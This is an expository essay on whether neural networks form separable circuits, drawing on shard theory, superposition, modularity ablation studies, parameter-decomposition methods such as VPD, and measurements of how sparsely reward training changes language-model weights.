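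Shards can also compete through the environment. In the AXRP interview, the host, Daniel Filan, mentioned people who keep Oreos away from themselves for their health, and Pope explained this as a conflict between shards. Someone who assigned fixed values to fitness and Oreos would weigh one against the other and gain nothing by hiding the Oreos. Hiding them makes sense if the desire for Oreos is strong only when they are in sight, since a person thinking about fitness can then keep that desire from becoming active. Udell similarly explains why some people alternate between avoiding bars and binge drinking. These examples fit the idea that motives depend on context well, but they concern human behaviour and don't show how the motives are arranged in the brain.

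In Udell's example of the crying baby, one reward strengthens both links of a chain, which is how the mergers Millidge imagined might begin. On this account, shard theory itself predicts that behaviours will be coupled if they regularly occur together, and separate only if their contexts seldom coincide. Udell also leaves open how much machinery shards share. They might all use the same feature detectors, which would give the network a single model of the world, or each might have its own. If they share detectors, the network could have separate motives and still process its input in one tightly coupled circuit.

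Udell describes large shards as negotiating, and argues that perfect negotiation would make the whole system behave roughly as if it had a single utility function (a consistent ranking of outcomes). Pope used to expect shards to make every mutually beneficial trade, but told AXRP that this now seems to require far too much computation. Finding the trades would require predicting all the contexts the learner will meet and how much weight each shard should have in them.

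It is also unsettled whether shards choose actions themselves or bid for control of a shared planner, as the commenter on *An ML interpretation of Shard Theory* suggested for some shards. Damage would affect the two arrangements differently. Removing a shard that acts directly, such as a reflex to lick a lollipop in view, would remove one behaviour. Removing the shared planner would harm all planned behaviour, while removing a shard that bids for it would change which plans the network carries out without harming its ability to plan. Two motives could therefore pass a double dissociation test even though both depend on the same planner.

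Millidge looked for the kind of competition shard theory describes in the basal ganglia, a group of structures deep in the brain that help select actions. Some of their pathways excite specific actions and others inhibit them, which suggests some competition of this kind. But other areas, such as the motor cortex, seem to largely carry out the chosen action, and he knew of no comparable competition there. People also have to suppress a competing response in the Stroop task, where they name the ink colour of a word that spells a different colour and must avoid reading the word instead. He found this inconclusive, because the conflict could be between a fast, stored response and a slower, deliberate one.

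### Does the theory need separable weights?

In a comment on Pope and Turner's essay, AI safety researcher Fabien Roger questioned how much the idea of shards adds. Roger compared their account with AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go-playing system, which judges positions with a learned value function. Shard theory seemed to Roger to replace that function with a collection of shards. But neural networks often learn to respond differently in different contexts, so Roger expected an ordinary value network to be highly context-dependent already, and asked what shard theory predicts beyond that.

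In a comment on Jacy Reese Anthis's essay *Unpacking "Shard Theory" as Hunch, Question, Theory, and Insight*, Turner informally predicted what an agent would learn if training rewarded it for reaching a red exit that was always somewhere in the right half of a maze. Turner expected the policy to contain one component that raises the logits of moves to the right and perhaps another that raises the logits of moves towards red things. The agent might then head for red squares when it sees them and go right when it doesn't. Turner treated the claim that trained agents don't pursue reward itself as a separate matter, so evidence for that claim does not establish that such modular influences exist.

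Observing the predicted behaviour would not settle whether the network has separable parts either, because one tightly coupled circuit could also compute the rule "go right unless something red is visible". Two behaviours can seem independent while sharing every weight, as in the six-weight policy with rotated features. To support separable parts, researchers would have to show that they can weaken either the attraction to red or the tendency to go right without removing the other. Turner and others later looked for such parts in a network that solves mazes.

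Pope and Turner's definition of a shard does not require this kind of separation. It specifies when a computation is active and which rewards shaped it, but not how far its weights overlap with those of other shards. Drori's *Operationalizing the definition of a shard* proposes making the definition measurable by looking for directions that recur across many weight updates. When the host of AXRP asked Pope whether the same shard could both generate plans and judge them, Pope declined to take a position because he saw no evidence favouring one way of dividing shards over another. Millidge interprets shards as loosely coupled subnetworks. Evidence for one big circuit would count against that interpretation, but a weaker version of shard theory, in which past rewards create context-dependent motives within shared weights, could still be true.

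## The case that functions are separate but share neurons

The LessWrong post *Why I'm bearish on mechanistic interpretability* argues that studying a network's weights and activity is "pretty doomed". Training leaves imprints of the outside world on a network, and the post argues that there is "no reason" for these imprints to be concentrated in one spot. (The post calls things in the world "shards", but not in shard theory's sense.) If every imprint is spread across the whole network, researchers will find no separate parts to study, much as the one-big-circuit hypothesis predicts.

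One commenter asked what "one spot" meant. They agreed that an imprint need not sit in any particular set of weights, but thought this only meant that researchers need to describe the weights differently, following the steps of the algorithm the network has learned. The parts in such a description could exist without lining up with neurons, layers or attention heads. Another accepted the post's argument for weights but not for activity. When several conclusions depend on recognising the same kind of situation, training has some reason to build one feature they can all use instead of many incomplete copies. The post's writer replied mainly that the features researchers find describe text and not the reality behind it, which leaves open whether the network's parts are separable.

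The first commenter's answer amounts to a third position, that functions can share every neuron and still be separate. In the six-weight policy, both features were active in both situations, yet a reward in one situation did not change the policy's behaviour in the other.

### Superposition and modularity

A layer's activity is a list of numbers, one per neuron. Researchers can describe the same activity in other coordinates, just as a surveyor can measure a field along its edges instead of north and east. One reason to expect neurons to be poor coordinates is superposition, the idea that a network represents more features than it has neurons by giving them overlapping directions.

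Suppose a layer with two neurons has to represent three features. It can give each feature a direction at 120 degrees to the other two: (1, 0), (−0.5, 0.87) and (−0.5, −0.87). A neuron in the next layer reads a feature by taking the inner product of the layer's activity with that feature's direction. When only the first feature is present, the neuron that reads it gets 1 and the other two get −0.5, which becomes zero if they discard negative values. When the second and third features occur together, the activity is (−1, 0), and the neurons that read them each get 0.5 instead of 1. Representing more features than there are neurons in this way, which is called superposition, therefore causes few such errors when features rarely occur together.

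The values of −0.5 also make the network look more connected than it is. A list of the links between features would include negative links from the first feature to the readers of the other two, although these serve no purpose. Olah, Turner and Conerly (2025), in *A Toy Model of Interference Weights*, call such links interference weights. They consider them a central problem in moving from explaining a model's behaviour on one example to understanding its circuits as a whole.

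Saha and colleagues stress that superposition, in which features share space, is a separate question from modularity. Two networks might both spread their activity over every neuron, yet only one might have directions that separate its functions. Superposition does limit how cleanly a network can separate features, though. In the two-neuron layer, deleting the first feature's direction also deletes part of the other two, because three directions in a plane cannot all be independent.

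### Three levels of modularity

To test for separable functions, Saha and colleagues multiply one layer's activity by a square matrix, which gives the same information in new coordinates. They divide these coordinates into a block for function A, a block for function B, and a residual block for everything else. To ablate function A, they set its block to zero and convert the result back to the original coordinates.

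They define three levels of modularity by what the matrix may do. At the unit level it can only reorder the neurons, so each function must have neurons of its own. At the orthogonal level it can rotate the activity. At the linear level it can also stretch and shear the activity, with a limit on how unevenly it stretches different directions. Each level allows everything the previous one does.

Stretching and shearing can help separate functions whose directions overlap. Suppose function A uses the direction (1, 0), function B uses (0.6, 0.8), and both are active with strength 1, so the total activity is (1.6, 0.8). Removing everything along A's direction leaves (0, 0.8), which is missing part of B's contribution. A general linear map can use the two directions as coordinates. Setting A's coordinate to zero then leaves (0.6, 0.8), which is B's full contribution.

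The researchers learn the matrix by gradient descent. For recurrent networks, which feed their own activity back in at each time step, they train it together with two simple readouts. One readout has to perform task A from the first block alone, and the other has to perform task B from the second. They then ablate each block while the network runs on new trials and calculate a double-dissociation index:

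index = (smaller intended drop in accuracy) − (larger unintended drop)

Negative values count as zero. The index is high only if each ablation harms its own task much more than either ablation harms the other task.

In one experiment, networks received noisy evidence about motion and colour, along with a cue about which to report. They averaged 87.2% accuracy on both. Ablating the motion block reduced motion accuracy by 36.4 percentage points, to 50.8%, and colour accuracy by 3.6 points, to 83.6%. Ablating the colour block reduced colour accuracy by 31.4 points, to 55.8%, and motion accuracy by 2.6 points, to 84.6%. Subtracting the larger unintended drop from the smaller intended one gives an index of 0.314 − 0.036 = 0.278. Perfect separation would give about 0.37 on this task, because guessing gives 50% accuracy. The separation appeared only at the linear level, and the index stayed near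 zero when the matrix could only reorder neurons or rotate.

The same networks show that finding information in a direction does not prove that the network uses it. Saha and colleagues found one direction that accounted for about 77% of the variation in the motion evidence and another that accounted for about 76% in the colour evidence. Deleting either direction changed accuracy by less than half a percentage point. The networks depended on a larger subspace, and the separation levelled off once each block had about 15 to 20 of the 256 dimensions.

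The main experiment used recurrent networks that had each learned 11 tasks. Saha and colleagues compared two tasks that share no computation: responding in the direction opposite to a stimulus, and reporting the stronger of two stimuli. Some networks used softplus neurons, which smoothly push negative values towards zero, and others used tanh neurons, which squeeze all values into the range from −1 to 1. In the softplus networks, 74% of neurons varied much more during one task than the other. Only 30% did in the tanh networks, which had led earlier researchers to conclude that tanh networks were not modular.

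The table gives the index for these two tasks, along with results from Swin, a transformer that classifies images.

| Level | Index, softplus | Index, tanh | Style selectivity, Swin | Content selectivity, Swin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unit | 0.59 | 0.00 | 1.1 | 1.0 |
| Orthogonal | 0.73 | 0.37 | 7.2 | 2.6 |
| Linear | 0.70 | 0.47 | 16.1 | 5.3 |

The tanh networks look like one big circuit at the level of neurons. Even a learned search for the best assignment of neurons to tasks raised the index only to 0.08. Rotating the same activity revealed a clear double dissociation, and applying a general linear map revealed a stronger one.

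Not every function in a tanh network is separable, though. Saha and colleagues also tried to separate the two-stimulus comparison from a version with a delay between the stimuli, and from one in which the network had to ignore a second input channel. Even with the most favourable settings, the index never exceeded 0.002 in tanh networks or 0.052 in softplus ones. These tasks share their core computation, so one would expect this failure if training reuses components. Whether a whole network counts as modular therefore depends on which functions one wants to separate.

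### Images and sentences

For image networks, Saha and colleagues repainted photographs in the styles of different paintings. They trained the matrix to place images of the same scene close together in one block and images in the same style close together in the other. Each test image had 99 others with the same content and 99 with the same style. The researchers counted how many of each image's 99 nearest neighbours shared its style, first in the style block and then in the content block. Style selectivity is the first count divided by the second, averaged over the images, so a value of 1 means no separation.

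Swin's style selectivity was 1.1 when the matrix could only reorder neurons and 16.1 when it could be a general linear map. Several other types of image network gave similar results. But in ResNets, an older family, style selectivity never exceeded 1.3, even with the general map.

For language models, the two functions were grammar and meaning. The researchers paired each sentence with paraphrases and with sentences that had the same grammatical structure but different words. They measured how much better the intended block was than the other at finding each kind of match, from 0 (no better) to 1 (only the intended block succeeds). In GPT-2 XL, both scores were 0 when the matrix could only reorder neurons. With a general linear map, they were 0.95 for grammar and 0.79 for meaning. The meaning result is less surprising because paraphrases often share words, but the sentences that matched in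 grammar shared few.

These tests are weaker than the ones on recurrent networks. The paper's abstract describes ablation in vision and language models, but the experiments on those models measure retrieval. They show that information about style and information about content lie largely in different directions, without showing that the network could lose its ability to recognise objects and still distinguish textures. The motion and colour experiment is a good reason not to assume that it could, since deleting highly informative directions there did almost nothing.

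A flexible enough map might also create a separation that the network doesn't have. Saha and colleagues tested for this in the motion and colour networks. The learned maps had an average index of 0.26, compared with 0.0009 for random maps that stretched the activity by the same amounts and 0.010 for maps trained on shuffled answers. Shuffling the labels also removed the separation in Swin. The separations therefore reflect something in the networks, although some Swin maps stretched certain directions about 10,000 times as much as others.

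The method can only test two functions that a researcher has named in advance. It does not show how many parts a network has, or whether the two functions are natural units of its computation. It also leaves a residual, and ablating this in the motion and colour networks reduced accuracy on both tasks from 87% to about 72%, so both relied on something outside their own blocks. These networks therefore have two largely separate subspaces with some shared support.

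### Why training might separate directions

Jarvis and colleagues found that sharing neurons speeds up learning, which seems to favour one big circuit. But a network may also save space by representing independent things in separate subspaces. Shai, Amdahl-Culleton and colleagues tested this in *Transformers learn factored representations* (2026), using small transformers trained to predict artificial sequences.

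Five independent processes generated each sequence. At every step each process produced a symbol, and the five symbols together determined a single token out of 432. The network saw only the tokens, and nothing in them indicated that there were five processes. To predict the next token, it had to track the state of each process, which takes two numbers per process. Tracking the processes separately therefore takes 5 × 2 = 10 dimensions, while tracking every combination of states takes 3⁵ − 1 = 242.

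The trained networks used the compact arrangement. About 10 dimensions accounted for 95% of the variation in their activity, whereas a joint representation would have needed 135. The networks represented the processes in perpendicular subspaces. Larger networks, whose 480 dimensions left ample room for the joint representation, gave similar results. When Shai and colleagues added dependencies that made separate tracking inaccurate, the networks still learned to track the processes separately first, then gradually used more dimensions to capture the dependencies.

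This suggests that training by prediction has some bias towards separate subspaces, even when they temporarily reduce accuracy. The evidence concerns how networks represent what they have inferred, not which weights compute it. It also comes from data that the researchers built from independent or nearly independent parts, and it is unclear how closely text or a video game resembles such data.

### Dividing the weights

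A subspace describes activity in one layer, whereas the commenter wanted a new description of the weights. Parameter decomposition is an attempt to provide one. The first version was attribution-based parameter decomposition (APD). *Decomposition of Small Transformer Models* (2025) explains that APD splits a trained network into components that add up to its weights, and trains them so that only a few need to be active on each example. Each component was as large as the whole network, so the method used a lot of memory. *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (2025) introduced SPD, a version that needs fewer computing resources. It uses much smaller components and a second network that learns to predict which ones are needed for each input.

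Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026) extended this to a complete language model in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, using adversarial parameter decomposition (VPD). Half of the team works at Goodfire, an interpretability company.

VPD begins by writing each weight matrix as a sum of rank-one pieces. A rank-one piece has one direction that it reads and one that it writes. It takes the inner product of the incoming activity with the first direction, and outputs the second direction multiplied by the result. For example, one piece might read (0.8, 0.6) and write (1, 1), while another reads (−0.6, 0.8) and writes (1, −1). Together they make this matrix:

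| | From input 1 | From input 2 |
|---|---|---|
| To output 1 | 0.2 | 1.4 |
| To output 2 | 1.4 | −0.2 |

Both pieces contribute to all four weights, so changing any single weight disturbs both functions. But the input (0.8, 0.6) has an inner product of zero with the second piece's read direction, so the matrix turns it into (1, 1) whether or not the second piece is present. The matrix therefore separates fully into these two pieces, even though they share every weight. A matrix can have more pieces than rows or columns, which allows for superposition. VPD puts whatever the pieces do not reproduce of the weights into a leftover component, which training keeps small.

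Countless sets of pieces add up to the same matrix, so VPD needs a way to choose among them. It trains a second network to give each piece an importance between 0 and 1 for every token, and penalises the total importance so that the model needs as few pieces as possible at a time. A further penalty discourages pieces that matter on many different inputs. Without it, several unrelated functions could end up in one piece.

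The program then checks whether the pieces it marked as unimportant really are. It multiplies each piece by a number between its importance and 1. A piece with importance 1 stays as it is, while one with importance 0 can shrink by any amount or disappear. The model's output should stay the same whatever numbers the program picks. Trying every combination would take too long, so the program picks some at random and uses gradients to search for others that change the output as much as possible. This search for the worst case is the "adversarial" part and the main difference from SPD.

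The worst-case search matters because removing all the unimportant pieces together is too easy a test. Two pieces might cancel out, so that removing both does nothing but removing either one changes the output. The search makes VPD count both as important. It also rules out fake explanations. One could invent a separate piece for every training example, make it reproduce the right output, and declare all the others irrelevant. Such pieces would pass the easy test without showing how the network works, but they would fail once the search switched some of the others back on.

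### How well the pieces account for a model

Bushnaq and colleagues applied VPD to a four-layer transformer with 67 million parameters, 28 million of them outside its token tables. They allowed for up to 38,912 pieces, and the model used about 10,000. On average, 205 pieces, or 2.1% of those in use, had some importance for a given token.

They measured the quality of the reconstruction by the model's average prediction error, where lower is better. The original model scored 2.71. The reconstruction scored 2.72 with all the pieces active but without the leftover component, 2.84 with random ablation of the unimportant pieces, and 2.94 when they kept, for each token, only the pieces with some importance for it. The original model had already reached 2.94 after about 12% of its training, so the 205 pieces capture the basics of its behaviour but miss much of what it learned later.

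The worst-case test gave a less favourable result. Bushnaq and colleagues measured the change in the output with KL divergence, which is zero when two sets of probabilities match. The divergence was 0.83 after 20 steps of searching for the most harmful combination, 3.8 after 80 steps and 25 after 160, by which point the output had little in common with the original. Evidently, pieces that seem irrelevant individually can ruin the output in certain combinations. They expect a better version of VPD to resist such searches more, but they don't think complete resistance is desirable, because a search can always exploit tiny effects in circuitry that is nearly idle. They aren't sure how much resistance is enough. The pattern resembles Simon's nearly decomposable systems, in which interactions between parts are weak but can add up.

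A single function can also belong to one piece and still be spread over several attention heads. In the model's second layer, several heads attend to the previous few tokens. When Bushnaq and colleagues ablated the pieces of that layer's query matrix (which helps determine what each head attends to) one at a time, only one of them greatly reduced this attention, and it did so in several heads at once. The same piece was important for 96.7% of tokens, so damaging it would affect almost everything the model does, as the one-big-circuit hypothesis predicts for damage to any part.

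### Does the method assume what it finds?

One objection is that VPD presupposes modularity. Bushnaq and colleagues "take for granted" that a network doesn't use all its mechanisms on every input, and acknowledge that otherwise it could not be decomposed. They also note that if the pieces didn't have to be simple, one could call the entire model "one big parameter component" and the decomposition would be complete. VPD would therefore divide even a tightly coupled network into thousands of small pieces, so the existence of the pieces is not evidence for modularity.

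But the assumption could have failed in ways the researchers would have noticed. In a tightly coupled network, VPD would have to mark a large share of the pieces as important for every token, or reproduce the output badly. The figure of 2.1% counts against the extreme version of the one-big-circuit hypothesis, in which every part is involved in everything the network does. This evidence would be stronger if the reconstruction were better, and if there were a comparable figure for a network known to be tightly coupled.

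When Bushnaq and colleagues varied the number of pieces VPD could use from half to four times the usual number, the number it used stayed between 6,500 and 7,000, so VPD does not seem to divide the weights as finely as it can. However, runs from different random starting points produced pieces that matched only partly, so there may be more than one good way to divide the model.

Editing a model is a better test, because it shows what else changes when someone alters a piece. Bushnaq and colleagues found six pieces in one matrix that were active almost only on the first character of an emoticon, such as the colon in ":)". They changed one piece's write direction to strongly promote the letter "o", which turns the emoticon into a surprised face. The edit worked, but a conventional method, training small add-on matrices (LoRA) on 947 examples, achieved the same change and disturbed other text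 less. With only 10 training examples, LoRA still disturbed the surrounding text less than the hand edit, but disturbed text elsewhere more. Bushnaq and colleagues call the example "cherry picked", because they chose a task for which the model seemed to have a few dedicated pieces.

*Targeted Recovery of Weight-Space Mechanisms From Neural Networks* (Vigouroux and Sharkey, 2026) provides stronger evidence, although it is not an independent check because Sharkey also worked on VPD. Their variant of VPD looks only for the pieces needed for a chosen set of inputs and leaves the rest of the network in one large remainder. They tested it on a 12-layer language model, using two lines of Python, "import numpy as np" and "import pandas as pd". Of the 248 pieces they found, some mattered only for the first line, some only for the second, and the rest for both. Deleting the line-specific pieces removed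 the model's ability to complete "np" or "pd" and left its output on other text almost unchanged.

Vigouroux and Sharkey then swapped the write directions of two pairs of pieces. The model began to complete "import numpy as" with "pd" and "import pandas as" with "np", and its predictions on most other text hardly changed. They had trained the pieces to interfere little with other text, which partly explains why deleting them did so little harm, but they had not trained the pieces to work after a swap. Even a search designed to find separable pieces can succeed only if the network's weights contain them.

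In the same study, Vigouroux and Sharkey also ran a simpler decomposition that used only the two lines of Python. Its pieces reproduced the completions, but deleting any of them had heavy side effects elsewhere, so reproducing a behaviour isn't enough to show that a decomposition has isolated it. A researcher who had tried only this version might have concluded that the two completions were inseparable from the rest of the model.

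Two memorised abbreviations are an easy case, as Vigouroux and Sharkey acknowledge. They also tested a much broader case, the model's knowledge of CSS, the language that controls the appearance of web pages. In the four-layer model from the VPD study, they found 1,638 pieces that the model needs for CSS. With only these pieces, the model still predicted CSS roughly as before, but its predictions for Python, English and everything else collapsed. Many of the 1,638 were also active on other kinds of text, so deleting them all would have damaged much more than CSS. Vigouroux and Sharkey therefore selected pieces that were rarely active elsewhere, including one that responded to indentation in CSS but not in Python. Deleting such pieces one at a time made the model worse at CSS and did not affect its performance on other languages.

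The method could also miss parts. If a network has several redundant mechanisms for the same behaviour, a few pieces may be enough to reproduce it, leaving the other mechanisms undetected in the remainder. Deleting the pieces that the method found might then leave a working backup.

All these experiments examine networks after training, so they don't show what a reward does to the pieces. Bushnaq and colleagues suggest a way to find out. Each piece is a direction in the space of possible weights, so one can describe any update as strengthening some pieces, weakening or altering others, and adding something new. If rewarding an answer mostly changed a few pieces that other behaviours don't use, this would support separable circuits. If it mostly changed shared pieces, like the one that looks back at recent tokens, rewarding one behaviour could affect nearly all the others, even in a network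 that divides neatly into parts.

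## How much of a network a reward changes

Millidge describes one big circuit in which each reward alters every aspect of the network. Researchers can easily check this for a language model's weights by saving them before and after training with rewards and counting how many differ. Counts published since 2025 range from under 1% of the weights to over 99%, depending on how long the training ran and especially on how precisely the computer stored each weight.

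### The first count

Mukherjee, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models*, compared published models before and after reinforcement learning. The training left between 68.5% and 96.0% of the weights unchanged, a share they call update sparsity. The share was 86.0% even for DeepSeek-R1-Zero, which had trained for about 8,000 steps. Training models to imitate example answers left only 6% to 15% of the weights unchanged.

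Nearly every layer and weight matrix had a similar share of the changed weights, except for the normalisation layers, which rescale the activity and hardly changed. The rank of a matrix is the number of independent directions it contains, and the changes to the weight matrices had, on average, more than 99% of the maximum possible rank.

Mukherjee and colleagues then repeated two training runs, freezing every weight that had not changed the first time. The new models scored at least as well as the originals. One scored 72.2% on a set of maths problems, compared with 69.8% for the original. More than 90% of the new models' weights matched the originals to within 0.00001. Much of this match is automatic, because the frozen weights had the same values in both models, but the scores show that the model could learn without changing those weights.

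In two runs that differed only in their random seed, about 60% of the weights that changed in one run also changed in the other, compared with 37% expected by chance. Mukherjee and colleagues concluded that training by reward changes a small, fairly consistent subnetwork and leaves most other weights untouched throughout.

The sparsity is not specific to reward, so it does not by itself show that circuits are separable, with each reward changing only the circuit behind the rewarded behaviour. When developers trained a model to imitate correct answers that it had written itself, 91.2% of the weights stayed the same. When they used DPO, a method that learns from pairs of preferred and rejected answers, on text unlike the model's own, only about 7% did. Mukherjee and colleagues therefore attribute the sparsity mainly to training on text that the model was already likely to produce.

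### A stricter count

Mukherjee and colleagues treated two weights as equal if they differed by no more than 0.00001. This fixed threshold doesn't suit bfloat16, the format in which most language models store their weights. A bfloat16 number has only two or three significant digits, so the values it can take are close together near zero and further apart for larger numbers. A weight that doubles from 0.000001 to 0.000002 moves past more than 100 possible values but counts as unchanged. In one of the models, lowering the threshold to 0.00000001 reduced the share of weights counted as unchanged from 80.8% to 52.5%.

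In *The Path Not Taken*, Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) counted a weight as unchanged only if its stored value was identical after training. (This is a different group from the one behind *SFT Conflicts, RL Coexists*.) Training by reward left 36% to 92% of weights unchanged, while training by imitation left 0.6% to 19%. The lowest figures for reward came from long runs on a mixture of maths, code, science and puzzles.

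They also compared where the changes fell in five models that had started from the same weights but were trained on different data with different methods. In one block of the network, 55% to 60% of the weights that changed in either of two runs changed in both, compared with 37% to 47% expected by chance. The changes formed bands along the rows or columns of each matrix. These bands appeared early in training and stayed in place as more weights changed.

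### Three gates

Zhu and colleagues explain the pattern by three successive effects, which they call gates. The first limits the size of each update. In training by reward, the model learns from answers it has just written, and common methods restrict how far one update can shift its probabilities. For a small change Δ to the weights, the KL divergence between the old and new probabilities is approximately

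KL ≈ ½ Δᵀ F Δ

where F is the Fisher information, a matrix that measures how strongly the model's probabilities respond to changes in the weights. If the KL divergence cannot exceed K, a step in a direction with sensitivity f can be at most √(2K/f) long. A direction that is 100 times as sensitive therefore allows a step only a tenth as long.

The second gate is the geometry of the starting model. Earlier training determined which directions are sensitive, so a limited update can move the weights further in the insensitive ones, whatever the reward is for. The third gate is numerical precision, since rounding hides changes that are too small for the number format to represent.

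The evidence for the third gate is good. When Zhu and colleagues raised the learning rate, so that more changes were large enough to register, most of the sparsity disappeared. They also cite separate work in which storing the weights in a 32-bit format had the same effect.

To test the second gate, researchers rewrote the attention weights in two layers of a model without changing the function either layer computed. They then trained the model and compared which weight positions changed with those that changed in a run from the original weights. The overlap fell to chance in the two rewritten layers but stayed high in the others. The bands of changed weights therefore depend on the starting weights and not just on the rewards.

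It is less clear that sensitivity is the reason. Rewriting a layer also changes which of its weights are large or small, and a smaller change is enough to show up in a small weight, because the values that can be stored are closer together near zero. Zhu and colleagues found that visible changes fell on small weights more often than chance would predict.

A further experiment modestly supports the second gate. The sensitive directions take too much computation to measure directly, so the researchers used "principal weights", the largest entries in a simplified version of each matrix, as a stand-in. Training only the top half of the weights by this measure gave an average score of 53.8% on four maths tests. Training only the other half gave 55.4%, and training all the weights gave 57.4%.

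### Why a dense gradient can leave weights unchanged

Miahi and Belilovsky found that nearly every weight receives some gradient at each step, even though about 99% of the bfloat16 values in their experiments stayed the same from one step to the next. Mukherjee and colleagues had taken unchanged weights as a sign that those weights received no lasting gradient.

The explanation starts with Adam, the usual method for turning gradients into weight changes. Adam keeps a running average of each weight's gradient and divides it by a running estimate of the gradient's typical size. A weight with a steady gradient therefore moves by about the learning rate each step, whether the gradient is large or small. In these experiments the learning rate was 0.000003.

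For a weight between 2ᵉ and 2ᵉ⁺¹, the bfloat16 grid has a spacing of 2ᵉ⁻⁷. A weight of 0.02 lies between 2⁻⁶ and 2⁻⁵, so its spacing is 2⁻¹³, or about 0.00012. The nearest grid point is 0.02002 and the next one up is 0.02014. If the weight starts at 0.02002 and rises by 0.000003 per step, its stored value changes only after it passes the midpoint, about 0.00006 away. It is still just short of the midpoint after 20 steps and passes it on the 21st. The table gives the same calculation for other weights, each starting at a grid point.

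| Weight | Grid spacing | Steps in one direction before the stored value changes |
|---|---|---|
| 0.0005 | 0.0000038 | 1 |
| 0.005 | 0.000031 | 6 |
| 0.02 | 0.00012 | 21 |
| 0.3 | 0.0020 | 326 |

Small updates can add up because training programs usually keep a 32-bit master copy of the weights. The program applies each update to this copy, and the model computes with a version rounded to bfloat16. If the updates to a weight keep changing direction, they may cancel out and never change its rounded value.

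The median weight in the five models that Miahi and Belilovsky examined was between 0.01 and 0.018, so most weights need many steps to show a change. A higher learning rate would reveal more changes, but in their experiments rates above about 0.000005 made training unstable.

*SparseRL-Sync* (Hu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) measured the same updates at several levels of precision. In a 30-billion-parameter model, each update changed 99.5% of the 32-bit weights on average, but only 0.6% of their bfloat16 copies. The figure was 2.4% in another 16-bit format with more finely spaced values, and 0.07% in an 8-bit format. A reward therefore changes nearly every weight or hardly any, depending on which copy one examines. Only changes to the rounded copy can affect what the model does next, although smaller changes to the 32-bit master copy may alter the rounded weights later.

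The few visible changes at each step were again spread widely. *AuroraRL* (2026) reports that one update changed 1.12% of the weights in a smaller model, scattered through almost every matrix. Hu and colleagues found a similar spread in a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token through only a few of its many "expert" subnetworks. About 98% of the expert matrices changed at every one of ten consecutive updates.

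This is evidence against the idea that training by reward changes only one layer or one expert. It is weaker evidence about a single reward event, because each update combines many answers, which may use different experts. In one of Mukherjee and colleagues' runs, for example, each batch contained 64 problems with four answers to each. Adam also makes the changes look more uniform than the gradients are. It can turn a tiny gradient into a normal-sized step, and its running average keeps changing a weight for a while after the gradient has fallen to zero.

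### Unequal gradients

A gradient can be non-zero and still too small to matter. Zhang, Mukherjee and Peng (2026), in *Understanding LLM Parameter Update Sparsity through the Lens of Fisher*, offer an explanation for why most gradients are small that does not depend on rounding. They use the Fisher information of each weight separately:

F_i = average of (∂ log π(y|x) / ∂θ_i)²

Here x is a question, y is an answer the model wrote, and θ_i is one weight. F_i is large if changing that weight would strongly affect the probability of the model's answers.

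The gradient from reward, g_i, is the average of each answer's sensitivity to the weight multiplied by how far that answer's reward was above or below average. Such an average cannot exceed the product of the two factors' typical sizes, so

|g_i| ≤ σ √F_i

where σ is the typical spread of rewards among answers to the same question. If half the answers earn 1 and half earn 0, σ is 0.5. A weight with an F_i of 0.0001 can then have a gradient of at most 0.005, whatever the reward is for.

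Zhang and colleagues suggest that F_i is small for most weights because the scores of likely next tokens tend to respond to a weight in similar ways. After "She drank a cup of", both "tea" and "coffee" are likely. A weight that raises both scores equally doesn't change their relative probabilities, so it has little effect on the model's choice. Averaged across all weights, sensitivity was 16% of what it would have been if every token in the vocabulary had been equally likely, and it fell to 4% over 1,000 training steps.

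They tested the account on a 1.7-billion-parameter model by ranking its weights by F_i before training. The top 1% included 47% of the 1% of weights with the largest gradients. Training only the top 0.1% of weights produced 85% of the improvement in maths from full training, and training the top 5% produced 99%. Training random sets of the same size did much worse.

Training therefore pushes nearly every weight to change at least a little, but changing a small fraction of them is enough for most of the learning. Zhang and colleagues point out that more than one such set of weights may exist, so theirs may not be the one that ordinary training relies on.

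Zhang and colleagues got good results by training the most sensitive weights, which also seems to conflict with the second gate, Zhu and colleagues' argument that updates avoid sensitive directions. Both findings could hold if principal weights are a poor guide to sensitivity. Adam could also help reconcile them, because it largely removes differences in gradient size, so the weights with the largest gradients need not change the most.

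### The same weights, moving in different directions

Two training runs can change many of the same weights without changing them in the same way. Wu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Sparsity Curse*, compared models that different developers had trained by reward from the same starting point. In one pair of 7-billion-parameter maths models, training had changed 14.3% of the weights in the first and 23.3% in the second. 11.5% of all the weights had changed in both, compared with about 3.3% expected by chance. Yet nearly half of these shared weights had moved in opposite directions, and the cosine similarity between the two updates was close to zero in almost every layer.

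Two runs can change the same weights in orthogonal directions. For example, if one run changes six weights by (1, 1, 1, 1, 0, 0) and another changes them by (1, −1, 1, −1, 0, 0), both change the same four weights, but the inner product is 1 − 1 + 1 − 1 = 0. The starting weights and the rounding grid may largely determine which weights can change visibly, while the answers and rewards in each run determine which way they move.

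Wu and colleagues were mainly interested in merging models by combining their weights, which often works well after training by imitation. The two maths models scored 87.3% and 90.8% on a set of school maths problems. Averaging their weights produced a model that scored 82.4%, below the 86.0% of the model they had both started from. By contrast, averaging two models trained by imitation, which scored about 86% and 87%, produced a model that scored 94%.

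Opposing weight changes cannot fully explain why averaging two models lowers their scores. In a smaller pair, one model trained on maths and one on code, only about a tenth of the shared weights had moved in opposite directions. Averaging the two models still reduced the score on a coding test to 15.2%, from 32.9% for the maths model and 36.6% for the coding model.

These results also weaken some of the evidence against coupling. Wu and colleagues found almost no similarity between two models that had both trained on maths, so low similarity between whole updates may reflect differences between training runs more than between behaviours. The near-zero similarity that *SFT Conflicts, RL Coexists* found between updates for different subjects therefore may not mean that those subjects affect separate parts of the network.

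### One direction, or thirteen numbers

Another way to measure the size of a change is to count the directions it needs. LoRA, the method used in *SFT Conflicts, RL Coexists*, freezes a weight matrix W and trains two thin matrices, A and B, beside it. *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) gives the output for an input x as

Wx + (α/r) BAx

where α is a fixed scaling factor and r is the rank. A reads r directions from the input and B writes r directions to the output. With r = 1, the update to each matrix is a rank-one piece, like those that VPD uses to describe a network's weights.

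Researchers at the AI company Thinking Machines found that when models were trained by reward, LoRA matched full training even at small ranks. *On the Implicit Reward Overfitting and the Low-rank Dynamics in RLVR* (2026) links this to a result in *On Predictability of Reinforcement Learning Dynamics for Large Language Models* (2025), which studied models trained with every weight free to change. The strongest rank-one part of the change in their weights was enough to reproduce nearly all the gains in reasoning. Recovering the gains from training by imitation took more directions.

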